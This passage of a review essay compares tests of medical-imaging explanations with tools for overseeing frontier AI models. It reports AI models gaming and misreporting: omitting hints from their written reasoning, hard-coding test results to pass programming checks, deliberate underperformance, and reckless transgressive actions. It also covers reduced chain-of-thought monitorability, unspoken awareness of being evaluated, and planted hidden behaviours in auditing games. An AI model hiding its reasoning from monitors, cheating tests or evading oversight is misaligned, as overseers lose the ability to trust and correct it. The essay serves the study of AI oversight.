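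Other work reports better localization. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had experts link boxes to reasoning steps in 12,000 medical images, and found that training on these annotations improved grounding and robustness. CheXTR, the model in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, outperformed competing models on two datasets at naming findings and placing them where radiologists had drawn boxes. RadFact, a scoring method described in *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (2025), checks whether each sentence is correct and its box is in the right place. A model could do well on all these measures by learning where radiologists draw boxes, even if its diagnosis depended on something else.

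*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) found that models were often less accurate on medical images when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly, and attributed this to their difficulty in perceiving subtle lesions. *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management* (2026) reports that outlining the location for a model can also mislead it, even when the outline is correct, depending on how software draws it.

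One design, tested in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026), makes the box part of the decision. The model first outputs a box, and software crops the image to that box before the model answers. The answer then cannot depend on anything outside the crop, except what the question reveals. This resembles MedicalPatchNet, where the map was exact by design. The crop guarantees only that the visual evidence lay somewhere inside it, and a badly placed box removes the lesion before the model can use it.

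Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, for faithfulness more directly, using images with and without the lesion. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present and still answered correctly on 84.9% of images that contained a lesion. But it did not improve on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from the same patient with and without a polyp. The gap between its denial rates on polyp-free and polyp frames stayed at 0.243. A later version that also learned from unedited images reached a gap of 0.612 on frames from a hospital that had supplied no training data. However, on a fresh set of edited images, it reported 22.0% of erased lesions as present, compared with 8.3% for the original MedScope-4B.

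## What carries over to the oversight of frontier models

Several of the systems in these medical tests, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. People also use these models to write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The people overseeing them need to know whether a model reached a good result for a bad reason or broke a rule along the way. These overseers rely partly on local explanations, which researchers have tested with designs much like those used to test heatmaps.

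### The explanations that overseers use

Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. A person or a second model acting as a monitor reads it for signs of error or misconduct.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's internal activations into parts that people can label. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions $d_j$, called features, with strengths $z_j$ that are almost all zero:

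$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it. The labels of the features active at a given word then partly describe what the model is processing there.

An attribution graph links such features in a diagram for a single prompt. Its arrows estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. Researchers usually compute the graph on a simplified substitute for the model, so they have to edit features in the real model to confirm an arrow. Attribution graphs seem to have had far less blinded or randomized testing than the other two.

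Developers already use interpretability tools in safety assessments. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions to further a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

### Hints as planted shortcuts

Adding a hint to a prompt is the counterpart of pasting a tag onto a radiograph. An experimenter asks a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B only when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and the model's written reasoning should mention it. Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 and found that such hints often changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

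In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to models trained to reason at length. Their main result, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), was that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hints that had swayed them from 39.7% of the time for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Two automated methods judged the reasoning. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale phrases and passed only unclear cases to a panel of models.

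| Hint | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags contain it | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
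| Someone obtained it from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by more than 40 percentage points on the professor's hint. Most of the reasoning evidently mentioned the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 often classified the argument as not depending on the professor's opinion. A mention alone could be enough for a monitor that only has to flag cases for investigation.

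The wording of the hint matters too. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model.

Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Young also reordered the options so that the target came first, which is barely a hint, and still found 186 switches to the target. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row also happened by chance, and the reasoning in those cases correctly omitted the hint, the acknowledgment rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

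The final reply alone is much less informative than the reasoning text. By a rough keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. The prompt asked the model to select an answer, so a short reply that doesn't mention the hint is not surprising, although Young calls this suppression.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

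Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that omits a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful. A hint may lead a model to write a bad argument for answer B, and that argument may then lead it to choose B. In that case, the argument is a cause of the answer even if it never mentions the hint.

The tests mainly used small models, whose reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. Replacing that reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%. A causal analysis also found that part of the hint's influence passed through reasoning that did not mention the hint.

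Their other main argument is weaker. They generated many reasoning texts for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of $k$ texts mentions the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 texts. But if each text has a probability $p$ of mentioning the hint, the chance is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, which reaches 90% when $p$ is only about 13%. An overseer who reads one text would still usually see no mention of the hint. For hints in data tags, generating more texts hardly raised the chance.

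The distinction affects what an overseer can do. An expert can check a bad argument for B on its merits without knowing about the professor. But reasoning that leaves out the cause, whatever we call it, does not help the overseer find out why the model keeps producing bad arguments.

### Written reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The problem persists in current frontier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card as defining monitorability as how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour.

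OpenAI says its findings on evading monitors come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them. It saw no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary, unrelated text, and found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. However, the decrease also appeared in the company's standard evaluations, so deliberate evasion cannot fully explain it.

The architecture may be part of the cause. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model repeat internal processing steps without writing anything down, and that its traces are much less legible than its predecessor's. Forkast also describes as an improvement a rise from 16.1% to 60.9% in "controllability", which measures how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning contains. The rise also has a drawback for monitoring, because a model that can shape its reasoning on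 request can more easily keep things out of it.

### Autoencoders on randomized models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the randomization test for saliency maps to language models. They replaced the models' weights with random numbers, trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and scored the resulting features. A language model scored each feature by writing a label for it and then judging, from the label alone, whether the right words were marked in a set of examples.

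For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped. In a control that gave each word a new random code every time it occurred, the scores were near chance. A high score therefore does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

Their likely explanation resembles the one Adebayo and colleagues gave for untrained networks whose maps trace edges. Suppose the input is already a sparse combination of concepts, $x = Dz$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

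$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse strengths $z$ are the same, so an autoencoder can still find tidy features. These features come from the text, just as the edges came from the image.

The features did differ in a way the scores did not capture. In randomized models they mostly responded to one or a few words, while in trained models they became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues criticize the scores and, because of this difference, do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing real. A closer clinical parallel is therefore Arun and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad located pneumonia better on a random network than on a trained one.

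In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. The partly randomized autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

The loosest version was not very random, though, because it let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature at right angles to the starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning.

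A second experiment avoids this objection. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. An overseer looking for an unusual fault would need the rare features. Neither team tested a frontier model, and the largest model they used had about 8 billion parameters.

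### Auditing games

An auditing game is the nearest counterpart to a blinded study. One team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The best-known game is by Marks and colleagues (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in that game found the hidden objective.

This result is better than that of Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, in which people with saliency maps were undecided about a faulty dog-breed classifier. But the auditors had several techniques besides autoencoders, so the result does not show how much the autoencoders contributed. The auditors also knew there was something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which concerns models that deliberately underperform, added harmless models to the game to penalize false alarms.

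Human teams cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as flattery or loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to disclose these. The investigator could chat with a model and use one extra tool, then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied text openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Autoencoders helped little overall. In one case they helped the investigator find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but two tools that did not look inside the model raised the count to 15.

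People often missed a model's flaw even when they saw evidence of it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder displayed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had similar trouble recognizing a model's flaw from heatmaps that highlighted bones.

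Success also depended on how the developers had planted the behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for one combination of training methods and 22.2% for another. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant the same three harmless quirks in small models of about 1 billion parameters, and tuned the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. With four tools that read or alter activations, the quirks were still much easier to find after some methods than after others. They were often harder to find when they had been mixed into the model's ordinary training than when they were added at the end, and harder still when one model had learned them from another's outputs.

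An unplanned fault would also arise through ordinary training. These tools may therefore be worse at finding such faults than auditing games suggest, just as saliency maps may be worse at finding shortcuts than experiments with sharp-edged tags suggest.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function whose parameters were called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30, so the original names evidently caused most of the errors.

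They collected many such experiments and asked a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict the results. Given the original conversation and a proposed edit, it estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations: a sparse autoencoder and two newer tools that describe activations in sentences.

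None of the tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night optimizing how the predictor used the tools. Similarly, Chapagai and colleagues found that saliency maps added almost nothing to the confidence score an overseer already had.

Karvonen and colleagues explain why planted quirks are easier to find than natural behaviours. A model trained to conceal a secret word may have that word active internally when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an auditor only has to look for something out of place. A natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt. The tools typically showed both the cause and the behaviour, but not the link between them. One tool's output explicitly stated that link for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

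The test was limited to tools that read activations without altering them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment. Some results may also be impossible to predict, so the highest achievable score is unknown. The predictors were frontier models, but the targets were smaller open-weight models.

Advocates of these tools often reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They report that in each case Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle whether such tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses, but the tool's advocates had chosen these cases as successes.

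The team also tested whether a model has special insight into itself by training two models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the result does not support placing extra trust in a model's account of itself.

### The chest drain again

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied one of these newer tools to the chest drain problem that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described. They selected 1,152 CheXpert radiographs in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. They trained a simple classifier on top of RAD-DINO, an existing network for chest images, and kept RAD-DINO's weights fixed.

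A sparse autoencoder split RAD-DINO's output into 12,288 features. The researchers kept the 120 that best separated images with a pneumothorax from those without, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored each from 0 to 10 without seeing any drain labels. It gave 24 features a score of 8 or more when asked which ones marked tubes or lines. When asked more generally for cues that are not evidence of a pneumothorax, it picked out 38, including features for a drain crossing the lung, heart monitor leads, text at the edge of the image and a strip of black padding.

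The researchers used these features to find directions in RAD-DINO's output that corresponded to the suspect cues, and penalized the classifier for depending on those directions. They measured accuracy separately for four groups of patients, defined by whether they had a pneumothorax and whether they had a drain. In the worst group, the original classifier was right 33.3% of the time. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%, and several of the corrected classifiers matched or exceeded that.

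Labelled features are less ambiguous than heatmaps here. When a heatmap highlights both a chest drain and the air beside it, a reader can't tell which one the model used, whereas the label "chest drain" refers only to the drain.

However, the audit did not show what the classifier used. RAD-DINO and the autoencoder's features were both independent of the classifier, and the researchers selected features by how well they separated the training images. The AI judge would have flagged the same drain features for a classifier that ignored drains. Adebayo and colleagues found the same kind of false alarm when saliency maps highlighted tags that a network did not use. The evidence for what the classifier used came from its errors and from the improvement after the researchers penalized the suspect directions.

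The judge also had help, because its general instructions told it to look for medical equipment, among other things, and drains are a well-known shortcut. The researchers used drain labels to balance the images from which they estimated the directions, and again to tune the method. Each test group had only 25 patients, so each patient accounted for four percentage points. An accuracy of 56% is still poor for a diagnosis, since guessing at random would get about half of each group right. The experiment confirms that an AI judge can recognize a suspicious feature among 120 candidates, but finding a shortcut that nobody had set up would be a harder test.

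### Why the clinical lessons might transfer

People judge a written rationale much as radiologists judge a heatmap, by whether it fits what they expect. If plausible heatmaps can reassure clinicians about a faulty model, fluent paragraphs may do so even more easily. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model never received the radiographs, yet its explanations of them could pass for reference explanations, so a fluent explanation does not guarantee that a model used the image.

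Applying the clinical evidence to frontier models is still an argument by analogy. Young used language models, not people, to judge written reasoning, as did Zaman and Srivastava, and the investigator in *AuditBench* was also an AI. To test the analogy, researchers could give software engineers a model's work with and without its reasoning, include some subtly harmful work, and count how often the engineers accept the harmful work in each case.

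The lesson that unknown faults are harder to find than suspected ones has stronger support. This was true of saliency maps, and Karvonen and colleagues found something similar when they moved from planted quirks to natural behaviours. Training that makes reasoning more faithful shows the same gap. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that gained 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

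### Why they might not

Unlike a heatmap, a model's written reasoning comes before its answer and can be part of the computation that produces it. A model that needs many intermediate steps may have to write some of them down, where a monitor can read them. In experiments by Bhowal and colleagues, editing a medical model's reasoning often changed its answer, which shows that the answer can depend on the written text.

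Hint tests may therefore be too pessimistic about serious misconduct. A model can adopt a professor's answer without writing out any reasoning, but planning a complicated deception that way may be much harder. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argued that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't show everything happening inside the model. Models also seem more open about some of the cues that worry overseers most, since in Young's tests they acknowledged the stolen answer key most often. Monitoring written reasoning becomes less effective as models do more of their reasoning internally, which is why a design like Astra's matters.

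Experiments are also easier to run on language models than on medical imaging models. DeGrave and colleagues had to swap markers by hand, and erasing a lesion convincingly is difficult. Changing a sentence in a prompt takes no special skill, and Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations, which each included several such edits, cost about one or two dollars each. Researchers can also strengthen or remove a feature inside the model and see whether the output changes. These experiments make it easier to check an explanation, but only if the researcher already has a suspicion to test.

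More detailed explanations are not necessarily more accurate. This weakens the last objection, that heatmaps are crude while autoencoder features and written reasoning can be used to name a concept. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, even tools that produced whole sentences did not help.

### What makes frontier models harder

Radiology researchers can ask an expert to outline a tumour. The outline helps establish whether a model's diagnosis was right, though it doesn't show what the model used. Nobody can similarly outline the correct reason for a frontier model's decision to restructure a program.

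The overseer of a frontier model may not know whether its answer is right. A biopsy or a later scan can often settle a diagnosis, but a novel proof or a large piece of software may be too hard for the reviewer to check. Chapagai and colleagues calculated how well an explanation separates right answers from wrong ones, which can't be done without a set of known errors. Editing the prompt and seeing whether the output changes doesn't require knowing the right answer, so that kind of test should carry over better than most.

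Training can also change the explanation. Young describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints, but the models' reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. If a developer directly penalized reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, the model might learn to omit that reasoning and keep misbehaving. Anthropic (2025) states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it has continued to avoid training on the model's chain of thought.

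The same can happen to internal signals. Fel and colleagues tried to erase background information from a network that classifies birds. A simple linear detector could then barely find the background at the layer where they intervened (AUROC 0.59). A more flexible detector still found it (AUROC above 0.98), and the linear detector worked again two layers later. An overseer who relied on the linear detector at the layer of the intervention would have concluded that the information was gone.

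Frontier models can also sometimes recognize an audit, which a radiology classifier cannot do. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of awareness that it was being evaluated or graded, and did not always put this into words. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, no ground truth exists for such unspoken awareness, so it is hard to check what interpretability tools suggest about it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

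### How well tested each lesson is

Researchers have tested several of these lessons on language models much less capable than frontier models. Those tests are stronger evidence than an analogy with medical imaging, but weaker than tests on frontier models would be.

| Lesson | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation can leave out a cue that changed the answer | Tested on frontier models of their time | Chen and colleagues on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 |
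| Explanations can score well even if the model has learned nothing | Tested on smaller language models | Heap and colleagues |
| Success at finding planted faults overstates success at finding natural ones | Tested on smaller language models | Karvonen and colleagues; Szablewski and colleagues |
| An explanation may add nothing to what the overseer already has | Tested on smaller language models, with frontier models as the overseers | Karvonen and colleagues |
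| Optimizing a model against an internal detector can defeat the detector | Tested on smaller models | Fel and colleagues |
| People follow a faulty model even when the explanation exposes the fault | Tested only in clinics | Jabbour and colleagues; the AI investigator in *AuditBench* is a partial parallel |
| The link between an explanation and an error can change in a new setting | Tested only in clinics | Chapagai and colleagues |
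| Plausible written reasoning makes people less likely to catch a frontier model's errors | Argued by analogy | Reader studies with heatmaps and boxes |
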